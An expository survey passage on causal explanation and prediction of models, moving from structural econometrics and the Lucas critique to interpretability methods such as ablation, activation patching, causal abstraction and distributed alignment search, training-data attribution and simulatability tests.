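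P = (a − s)/5

Q = (a + 4s)/5

With a = 120 and s = 0, the price is 24 and the quantity is 24. If rising incomes push a to 130, the reduced form gives a price of 26. An economist could have found that formula by studying past prices, without separating buyers from sellers. The same method works for a tax that the government has already raised and lowered many times, since, as Heckman puts it, "What happened before will happen again."

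Now the government introduces a 25% tax for the first time. If P is what sellers receive, buyers pay 1.25P, and their equation becomes Q = 120 − 5P. Sellers now receive 20, buyers pay 25, and the quantity falls to 20. The old reduced form doesn't include the tax, so it still gives a price of 24. Its 5 was the sum of the 4 in the buyers' equation and the 1 in the sellers'. The tax raises the 4 to 5, so the sum should now be 6. The structural equations still work because buyers and sellers respond to the prices they face exactly as before.

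To estimate those equations from ordinary market data, the economist needs something that directly affects only one side of the market. If good weather raises s from 0 to 10, the price falls from 24 to 22 and the quantity rises from 24 to 32. Weather directly affects sellers but not buyers, so buyers must be taking 8 more units because the price fell by 2, or 4 more per unit of price. The method assumes that weather doesn't change how much fruit people want, which the market data alone can't confirm.

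Some questions need only part of the structure. The buyers' equation, for example, is enough to work out how an imposed price would affect buyers' welfare. Other questions can't be answered even with the whole structure. The calculation above assumes that buyers react to a tax as they would to any other price rise. If the government instead set the tax at random every week, buyers could face a new kind of uncertainty, and past data wouldn't show how they would respond. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) summarises a later scheme of Heckman's, in which evaluating a past policy needs the least theory, applying the result elsewhere needs more, and forecasting a policy nobody has tried needs the most.

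### The Lucas critique

Marschak's fruit buyers respond only to today's price, but real people also respond to what they expect, and policy changes their expectations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that the large forecasting models of the time left this out. Economists fitted the models under one set of policies and then used them to simulate others, as though the fitted numbers would stay the same.

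One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, firms produce half a percent more than normal for each point of inflation they didn't expect, because they mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. They have learned to expect 2% inflation. An economist who studies this period will find a stable relation:

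extra output = 0.5 × inflation − 1

In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, as the formula implies. But a government would be wrong to conclude that permanent inflation of 4% would permanently raise output by 1%. Firms would come to expect 4%, the −1 in the formula would become −2, and the extra output would disappear.

Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. Earlier economists had calculated the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment by assuming that firms thought it permanent. But governments often used these credits temporarily, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, Lucas found an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave. In the most extreme case, the effect was about seven times as large. He expected that accounting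 for more realistic delays in investment would reduce the 4.5 figure somewhat.

He didn't deny that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting them for recent errors, so their forecasts could follow a drift that the models didn't explain. In his view, the features that made short-term forecasts succeed were "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

The logic of this argument is hard to fault, but Heckman calls the evidence that policy changes caused the drift mixed at best, although the supply shocks of the 1970s clearly did disrupt fitted relations. Structural models, which try to represent the mechanism, haven't done especially well either. Early ones often forecast worse than naive methods, and by 1999 economists had found few structural parameters that stayed stable.

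Economists have continued in two directions. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, describes structural estimation as a search for whatever stays the same under the policies in question, such as production technology or how heavily people discount the future. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) belongs to a line of work that tries to avoid modeling the whole structure by using the estimated effects of past policy surprises to choose policy. This matches the answer from a full model only if combinations of those surprises can reproduce any policy path the government might want, and in practice economists can estimate the effects of only a few kinds of surprise.

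### Why a false model can predict better

Statisticians have had a similar debate. In 2001 Leo Breiman described "two cultures" in statistics. People in the first assume that a particular random process generated the data and try to estimate it. People in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians had committed almost entirely to the first. Shmueli quotes his advice to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

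Shmueli treats these as different goals that call for different models. (Prediction here means the model's prediction of the world, not a person's prediction of the model.) The difference shows up in the expected squared error of a prediction, which has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the variation that even a perfect model would miss. Bias comes from using the wrong formula, and estimation variance comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain the data tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict cares only about the total error and may accept more bias in return for less variance.

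Suppose y = x₁ + 0.2x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and x₂ has a standard deviation of 1. An analyst has 50 records. If she leaves x₂ out, she treats its coefficient as 0, which is wrong by 0.2. If she includes it, she has to estimate the coefficient from noisy data, and her estimate will typically be wrong by about 2/√50 ≈ 0.28. The false model, which omits x₂, therefore predicts better on average. With 500 records, the typical error falls to about 0.09, and the true model predicts better.

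For one omitted variable, the general condition is that leaving it out improves predictions when

σ² > β²S

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β is the omitted coefficient and S is the sum of squares of whatever part of x₂ the analyst can't already predict from x₁. In the example this is 4 > 0.04 × 50 = 2. The false model does best when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effect is weak or the variables are closely related.

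This advantage comes entirely from having too little data and disappears as the sample grows, but more data doesn't remove the gap between association and causation. With a billion records, the regression of doctor visits on insurance alone would still give 3, and the effect of insurance would still be 1.

Philosophers once held something close to Gall's view. Shmueli traces the habit of treating explanation and prediction as the same thing to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which explicitly equated them. As a result, researchers often take a good fit to existing data as proof that a model will predict new data. When Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, they found 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something, and only seven of these had built or tested their predictions properly. Shmueli recommends scoring every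 model separately on explanatory and predictive power, since a high score on one doesn't guarantee the other.

### Explainable AI as a causal problem

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, tries to bring all of explainable AI under the causal approach. He argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the standard that would settle their disagreements, which is the true causal model of the system being explained. He means a *structural causal model*, which has an equation for each variable in terms of its causes and a probability distribution for outside influences.

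Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions about the data, the model and individual decisions. He then offers a theorem that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six completely, and a second theorem that anyone using a different causal model must get at least one wrong.

The theorems prove less than they seem to. Karimi defines a complete and accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the first theorem follows almost at once. The second assumes that the six questions are enough to distinguish any two causal models, which is nearly the conclusion. Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems are tautologies and replies that an ideal can be useful even if nobody reaches it, as the best possible classifier is in machine learning. This is a fair defence of having a standard, but it doesn't show that this standard is right for every explanation.

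A causal model can describe either the predictive model or the world. Karimi distinguishes the two, but his theorems refer to a single true model of the process that generated the data. In the first lender's case, an analyst who has the six weights has a complete causal model of the calculation, and no fact about applicants' lives would improve it. In the hospital's case, she has the complete calculation but still doesn't know why patients with asthma survived. The argument that explanations need a causal model of the world is therefore strong for questions about treatment and much weaker for questions about how a program computes its output. Karimi accepts that researchers can already trace causes exactly through the computation inside large neural networks, and sees the difficulty as condensing billions of steps into something a person can understand.

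Karimi acknowledges that causal models of the world are hard to find. Hidden common causes can mislead the standard methods, and the data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even unlimited observational data may support several causal models equally well. He therefore allows that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases. For higher stakes he recommends approximate causal models, because when conditions change, usually only one mechanism changes and the others stay the same, which is Haavelmo's case for autonomous relations applied to explanations.

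Karimi also presents an opposing view, without resolving the disagreement. Critics argue that people tend to reason about objects and forces, and ask questions such as what would have happened if an object hadn't been there. Such questions are hard to express as equations over a fixed list of variables. If the critics are right, someone could have the true causal model of a system and still lack an explanation that most people would recognise as one.

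## Observing cause and effect inside a system

Economists can rarely change one part of an economy and leave the rest alone, so they often have to infer causes from records. By contrast, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change every value inside a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

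### Causes and interventions

The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X. An analyst can't test h₁ in the first lender's model by raising an applicant's income, for example, because that would change h₂ as well. The definition requires only one such intervention, so a part can be a cause even if most changes to it make no difference.

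Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Two of the first lender's applicants, both with an income of 40, illustrate all three. One has a debt of 10 and scores 50. The other has a debt of 40, so h₁ = 0 and the score is −40.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What do applicants with h₁ = 0 score? | −40 |
| Intervention | What would the average score be if the lender set h₁ to 0 for everyone? | −10 |
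| Counterfactual | What would the applicant who scored 50 have scored if h₁ had been 0? | 20 |

Records are enough to answer the first question, but the second takes an experiment or a causal model. The third is usually the hardest, because it is about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Nobody can rerun a patient's illness with another treatment, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one value changed and everything else the same, so she can check the answers to counterfactual questions about the network.

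Watching a network's activations can reveal only associations. Suppose two networks each copy their input x into two places, u and v, but the first outputs u and the second outputs v. Their activations and outputs are the same for every input, so no recording can distinguish them. Setting u to 0 changes the first network's output but not the second's. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) constructs a network in which a probe can similarly read information that has no effect on the output. Finding causes inside a network therefore requires running an experiment, or working out from the weights what the experiment would show.

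### A network as a causal model

A neural network is a *causal model*, meaning a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights and architecture determine the rules. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged.

Anyone who has the weights therefore has a complete causal account of the network, as the analyst did with the lender's six weights. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that this account gives people no understanding of the principles behind the network's behaviour. At the other extreme, a record of inputs and outputs leaves out everything internal. Researchers want an account between these extremes that is short enough to understand and still accurate about what happens inside.

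### Removing a part

*Ablation* is the simplest experiment. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what people or animals can't do after it is damaged, and ablation applies the same idea to networks. The researcher runs the network on an input, then runs it again on the same input while overwriting the activation of the part being studied with a neutral value, and compares the two outputs. She repeats this for many inputs and, for comparison, with randomly chosen parts.

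Researchers set the neutral value to zero, the part's average activation, its usual activation plus random noise, or its activation on a different input (*resampling*).

The choice can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter. (A neuron here is a single number among the activations.) He measured the margin by which the model favoured the right answer:

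| What replaced the activations | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% lower |
| Their average on other questions | About none |
| Their values on another question | About none |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons | About none |

The activations of the 12 neurons were nearly the same from question to question. They typically differed from their averages by about 0.12, compared with a typical size of about 2.5. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model relied on, but swapping their values between questions changed almost nothing.

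The loan model can reproduce this. Suppose the lender adds a third term, h₃, which is always 100, and raises the score needed for a loan from 40 to 140. Setting h₃ to 0 would make most successful applicants lose their loans, while swapping h₃ between applicants would have no effect. By Woodward's definition h₃ causes the score, but it carries no information about the applicant. Both results are correct because the experiments measure different things. So a claim that some neurons "matter" is incomplete until the researcher says what she replaced their activations with. The two methods sometimes agree. When Yavuz tested other neurons on questions that required two steps of reasoning, zeroing and resampling did similar damage. He used small models and few questions, but one clear case is enough to show that the methods can disagree.

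Ablation can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. When the analyst sets h₁ to 0 for the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, h₂ stays at 20. Only an applicant with an income of −20 and a debt of −20 would have both values. The loan formula still works with these values, but a network with nonlinear steps might do something it never does in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a 2025 paper discussed further below, is about this problem. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests it may be more natural to set activations only to values the model actually produces. This helps but doesn't solve the problem, because one applicant on file has h₁ = 0 and another has h₂ = 20, but no real applicant could have both.

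### Parts that compensate

Ablating part of a network may leave the output unchanged because another part takes over. Suppose part P normally adds 10 to the output, and part Q adds 10 minus whatever P adds. Q therefore normally adds 0, and the output is 10. If a researcher sets P's contribution to 0, Q adds 10 and the output is still 10. She might conclude that P does nothing, although it had been producing the entire output.

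Real networks also compensate for missing parts. Yavuz cites Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found that a language model has backup components that take over when researchers remove the main ones. He also cites McGrath and colleagues, who gave the name "Hydra effect" to a similar pattern in which later layers make up for a missing earlier part.

The usual remedy is to hold the other parts fixed. If the researcher sets P to 0 and keeps Q at its original 0, the output falls to 0, which shows P's contribution. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* describes one method for doing this, *path patching*, which changes the connection between chosen parts while freezing others. It works only if the researcher knows which parts to freeze. The original experiment is still valid, since removing P does leave the output unchanged, and its result is the one needed to predict the effect of deleting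 P. Explaining how the intact network produces its output requires the result with Q fixed.

### Swapping a value

Ablation can show that a part matters, but not what it does. Setting h₁ to 0 lowers one applicant's score from 50 to 20, but this doesn't show that h₁ is income minus debt. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, tests a more specific hypothesis.

Geiger and colleagues introduce it in their 2021 paper with a program that adds three numbers. The program computes a + b + c by first forming S = a + b and then adding c. The experiment has three steps:

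1. Run the program on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), and record S, which is 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace S with 9. The program adds the 3 from the base input and outputs 12.

Now suppose a neural network also adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it computes a + b first and stores the result in a group of neurons, L. She follows the same steps, copying the activations of L from the source run into the base run. If her hypothesis is right, the network must output 12.

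An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so a network that stored b + c in L would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) separates the two:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

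The researcher therefore has to try many pairs of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the network gives the required output for every pair, L has the same role in the network as S in the program. This test is much more informative than an ablation because it shows what information L carries and how the rest of the network uses it.

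The same experiment works on language models. Yavuz asked three small models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). He then copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, and the models switched to that question's answer, Simba. Across all his two-step questions, copying 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and copying 12 random neurons never did. But copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of the effect was disruption, and the experiment doesn't show that these neurons hold only the intermediate answer.

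### When an algorithm truly describes a network

The theory of *causal abstraction* generalises the example of the three numbers to other algorithms and networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the underlying idea that a system has a particular causal structure if certain statements about the effects of interventions are true of it.

To apply the theory, a researcher first needs an *alignment*. This assigns each variable in the algorithm to its own part of the network, and includes a translation, τ, from activations to the values of those variables. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i that the translation covers,

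τ(N(x; i)) = A(τ(x); τ(i))

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must always give the same answer as translating the input and the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

An algorithm for a real task will rarely pass perfectly, so researchers measure how often it passes. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

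IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(bₖ; L ← L(sₖ)) = A(bₖ; S ← S(sₖ))]

Here n is the number of swaps, and bₖ and sₖ are the base and source inputs of swap k. The arrow means "replaced by", and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the adding network matches the program on 900,000 of the million pairs, its IIA is 90%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an algorithm with an IIA of 100% abstracts the network exactly, and one with a lower IIA abstracts it only approximately.

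If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the algorithm and the network give the same output. An algorithm that passes every possible swap therefore also matches the network's output on every input tested. This is the best case for Gall's "to put it another way", since a person who can run such an algorithm can predict the network's outputs on those inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to extend this to unfamiliar inputs in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. However, an algorithm can match every output and still fail most of the swaps.

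Geiger and colleagues applied these ideas to language in their 2021 paper. They trained two networks to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, such as whether one follows from the other. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". One network, based on the language model BERT, was right on 88% of new pairs, and the other on 46%. The correct answers came from an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. Swaps showed that the BERT-based network partly followed this algorithm, while the weaker network showed no sign of it.

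### Variables spread across neurons

These experiments assume that each variable has its own group of neurons. But networks often spread several variables over the same neurons, so swapping whole neurons can make a true hypothesis look false.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes two activations:

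h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0. The two formulas rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, so both inputs are still present, but each neuron mixes the two.

Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ stores the first input. She takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's first input with the source's should turn the base into (1, 1) and change the answer to "true".

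| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base, with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base, with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping h₁ fails. But if she rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. She can then swap the first coordinate, rotate the result forward again and let the network finish, which gives the required answer, "true".

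In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, learns it:

1. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of rotated coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. She starts with an arbitrary rotation and uses it to perform many swaps.
3. For each swap, she compares the network's output with the output that the algorithm requires.
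4. A computer adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this many times. The network's own weights never change.

A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates, some of which are left over for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

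Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested distributed alignment search on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the method found an alignment with this algorithm in the first layer with an IIA of 100%. The best alignment from a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. The method could also rule out an algorithm that predicted every output correctly. That algorithm stores the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step, and its IIA stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give.

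A perfect score may not show what a network has stored. In a language model, the same researchers found an alignment with an IIA of 100% for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then found that the representation could be split into parts that encoded the identity of each word. At that point, the model had stored the information needed to work out the relation between the words, but not the relation itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also questions whether mechanistic explanations are unique.

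### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations (and, in practice, reflections). More flexible maps make the test easier to pass, and with enough flexibility, passing is no longer evidence of anything.

Whether the two lenders' models differ inside depends on which maps the analyst allows. Swapping whole activations shows that they work differently. But in the first lender's model, 2h₁ − h₂ always equals income and h₁ − h₂ always equals debt. If the analyst may use these combinations as coordinates, swapping one applicant's income for another's gives exactly the score that the second lender's algorithm requires, so on this test the two models have the same mechanism. An analyst limited to rotations can't do this, because the two combinations aren't at right angles to each other.

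More flexible maps can even appear to find a variable that the network never computes. Suppose a network has memorised the sums of all 1,000 triples of digits. It writes (1, 2, 3) as the code 123 and looks up the answer, 6, without computing S = a + b. A flexible map can take the code 123, add the first two digits and get S = 3. To replace S with 9, it changes the code to one whose first two digits add up to 9 and whose last digit is still 3, such as 453. The network looks up 453 and outputs 12, as the hypothesis requires. The swap succeeds because the map does the addition that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

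In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under a few assumptions any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that setting any one layer's activations to the right values can produce any possible output. They argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions, though they acknowledge exceptions.

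They also show that computers can learn such maps in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm they tested checks the order of the names and chooses accordingly. With a flexible map, its IIA reached 100% even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In that case, an IIA of 100% is no evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

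One reply from supporters of causal abstraction is to keep the maps simple. When Geiger and colleagues applied rotations to untrained networks, they couldn't raise IIA above chance in small ones, and concluded that their method can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. IIA did rise when they made the hidden layer vastly larger than the input, so simple maps offer less protection in very wide networks. Sutter and colleagues also found that simple maps were more discriminating. In a model they followed through training, the flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

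Restricting the maps, however, assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that some variables are stored in other ways. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues themselves call this assumption too restrictive for a general theory and prefer to treat each choice of map as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Sutter and colleagues reply that nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They add that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that those maps had learned part of the task.

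A better defence is to test the map on cases unlike the ones used to find it. Sutter and colleagues concede that the map in their proof amounts to extreme overfitting, because it depends on perfect knowledge of the network and its activations. When they learned a map with one set of names and tested it with another, IIA was low. If the map had matched a real variable for the order of the names, it should have kept working, since the order doesn't depend on which names are used. This test would catch many false alignments, but a pass would support the algorithm only for the kinds of input and intervention the researcher tried.

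## Predicting what a system does when inputs or parameters change

How hard it is to predict a system's output after a change depends on what changes, who is predicting, and what help they have.

### Four kinds of change

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted a model to apartment sales on New York's Upper West Side. It has just two weights and a constant:

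price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet + constant

The constant is the same for every apartment, so it doesn't affect the differences below.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the model's price |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar kind of input | A one-bathroom apartment has 800 square feet instead of 700 | $100,000 higher |
| An unfamiliar kind of input | A 350-square-foot apartment has three bathrooms instead of one | $700,000 higher |
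| An activation | Someone sets the bathroom term to 0 for a two-bathroom apartment | $700,000 lower |
| A weight | Someone cuts the bathroom weight to 300,000, for the same apartment | $100,000 lower |

Anyone who knows how the model works can do all four sums in her head, but they require different knowledge. For familiar inputs, she may not need the right formula. Suppose every apartment she has seen has one bathroom per 700 square feet. A rule of $1,500 per square foot, plus the constant, then matches the model's price every time. For the 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, her rule gives $525,000 plus the constant, while the model gives $1,400,000 plus the constant. Her rule is off by $875,000, and she could not have discovered the error by checking more apartments with the usual ratio of bathrooms to floor area.

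To predict the effect of changing an activation, she needs to know both the correct formula and which intermediate values the model computes. Two models can compute the same formula through different intermediate values, as the two lenders' models did.

The effect of changing the training data is even harder to predict. Suppose a version of the model without the constant learned its weights from two sales. An apartment with one bathroom and 700 square feet sold for $1,050,000, and one with two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet sold for $1,700,000. Only weights of 350,000 for bathrooms and 1,000 for square feet fit both sales. If the larger apartment had sold for $1,800,000, the weights would be 525,000 and 750. Someone who knew only the old weights couldn't have predicted the new ones without the data and the fitting procedure.

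In a large network nobody can do the arithmetic by hand, so even for familiar inputs a person has to rely on some shorter rule, which may fail on unfamiliar ones. (A computer can run the changed network, but someone who does this has observed the output, not predicted it.)

Changing a network's activations also has less dependable effects than changing the apartment model, where removing the bathroom term always has the effect the formula implies. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on *steering*, which means pushing a network's activations in a direction that researchers have linked to some concept. The same push can work on one input and fail or cause side effects on another. In one case, researchers used chat conversations to find a direction linked to refusing requests, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Lee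 and colleagues want researchers to require successful prediction for claims about a network's internals, and they acknowledge that many current claims do not meet this requirement.

### Forecasting the effect of training data

Retraining a large network to see what would happen is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper forecasts. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example i an importance wᵢ, which is normally 1. Setting it to 0 removes the example. If f(w) is some output of the trained model, such as its error on a test question, their forecast is

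f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ gᵢ(wᵢ − 1)

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as example i becomes slightly more important. If g is 0.02 for one example and −0.05 for another, removing both should change the output by −0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03. Statisticians have long had a formula for these rates in simple models like linear regression, but they had only rough approximations for deep networks. MAGIC calculates the rates for deep networks exactly by working backwards through every step of training.

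To test the forecasts, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model each time and compared the actual errors with the predicted ones. With 1% of the examples removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The forecasts were worse with 20% removed, because the formula is a straight-line approximation that is accurate only for datasets close to the original. Forecasting a single output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

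These results depend on holding chance fixed. Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The expected squared error of any forecast f̂ therefore has two parts:

expected error = (f̂ − average outcome)² + variance between training runs

No forecast based on the data can reduce the second part. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by using the same starting weights and data order in every run. They can therefore say how one particular training run would have gone with slightly different data, which differs from predicting how a fresh run will go.

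*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting, before any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), whether a dataset will give a model unintended habits. In one test, the method predicted that a habit would appear 23.2% of the time, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Simpler methods based on keywords or meaning predicted 0%. The forecast was useful as a warning and took a fraction of the computing time of fine-tuning, but it was a poor estimate of how often the habit would appear.

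Language models can also make forecasts, but more information doesn't always improve them. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models predicted the rest of a training run's error curve from its first part. Adding background about the run slightly improved the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but made those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 worse. Most of the decline in accuracy came from runs that went through the same data several times. When the background included this detail, Claude typically predicted 2.7 times the actual improvement, and 43 of its 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. This mechanism is plausible, since repeating data can lead a network to memorise it, but Claude badly overestimated its effect.

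### Inference equivariance

How closely must a person's predictions match a model before it counts as interpretable to her? Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a formal answer, *inference equivariance*. In their example, a model receives two features of a coloured digit and outputs 1 or 0. A person reads the first feature as "is a one", the second as "is red" and the output as "is even". There are two ways to get from the model's input to an answer in her terms:

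```
   (0, 0)  ------- model m ------->  1
      |                              |
 translate (τ)                  translate (τ)
      |                              |
      v                              v
 not a one,  ----- person h ----->  even
  not red
```

She can let the model compute its output and then translate it, or she can translate the input and then reason about it herself. The model is interpretable to her if both routes always lead to the same answer:

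τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

If the routes agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable to her. Her predictions also have to match the model's mistakes. If the model classified red zeros as odd, a person who reasoned correctly about numbers would predict the wrong output for them.

The equation looks like the one for causal abstraction, but without the interventions. It compares only final answers, so it defines only the predictive sense of interpretability. A person who calculates 2x₁ − 3x₂ satisfies it for both lenders' models, whatever she believes about h₁ and h₂. The definition also depends heavily on who is predicting. Barbiero and colleagues point out that every function is interpretable in principle, since some translation and some way of reasoning will always match it. The definition becomes demanding only when it refers to a particular person with limited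 time and knowledge.

Proving that the routes always agree means checking every possible input. A 10 × 10 picture whose pixels are each black or white has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions. Checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Barbiero and colleagues address this problem by building models that first reduce the picture to a few concepts and then use only those concepts to choose an output. With ten yes-or-no concepts, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check, so the second step is easy to verify. Someone still has to trust that the model recognises the concepts correctly in all 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible pictures.

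The practical alternative is to test a sample. If a person correctly predicts the output for each of 300 randomly chosen pictures, she can be about 95% confident that she would be wrong on fewer than 1% of pictures from the same source. She learns much less about pictures from other sources.

### What a score has to beat

Researchers mostly use two of the tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input, as in the original proposal. In counterfactual simulation, they usually see an edited input and predict the new output, whereas the original test asked them to find an edit that would change the output. Both tests count correct guesses, but Lipton's strict notion of simulatability requires people to work through the model's calculations.

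The predictor might be a person alone, a person with an explanation, or another program. In each case a high score can be misleading. If a lender approves 90% of applicants, someone who always guesses "approve" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the lender's model, so someone who scores 92% with an explanation has gained very little from it.

A person can score well without understanding the system, and guessing the most common output is only one way to do it. If an image classifier is right 95% of the time, she can predict 95% of its outputs by naming what she sees in each picture. In counterfactual tests, she can often succeed by assuming that the edit didn't change the output.

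Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how accurately each person predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. They didn't test people on the explained examples, since an explanation can give away the answer. They also balanced the examples by whether the model was right or wrong, so that people couldn't do well just by knowing the true answers.

Forecasts about training need baselines as well. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a test in which a forecaster sees 1,000 training examples and how often a model chose misaligned answers before training, then estimates the chance that fine-tuning on those examples will make the model choose such answers significantly more often. The forecaster therefore has to predict the effect of the training, which takes more than noticing that the model already behaves badly.

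In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models to predict their own behaviour, and on one test the predictions became more accurate. But the average behaviour of a group of models, a baseline calculated without asking the fine-tuned model anything, also became a better predictor, because fine-tuning had made the model's behaviour more typical and therefore easier to guess. Only improvement beyond what this explains could be evidence of self-knowledge.

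### Can people predict a model they can see?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether showing people a model's weights helps them. In their first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated apartment prices. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight features, and they saw either its weights or only its outputs. Both models gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, each person saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

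People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its outputs. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, and did even less well than people who saw no weights.

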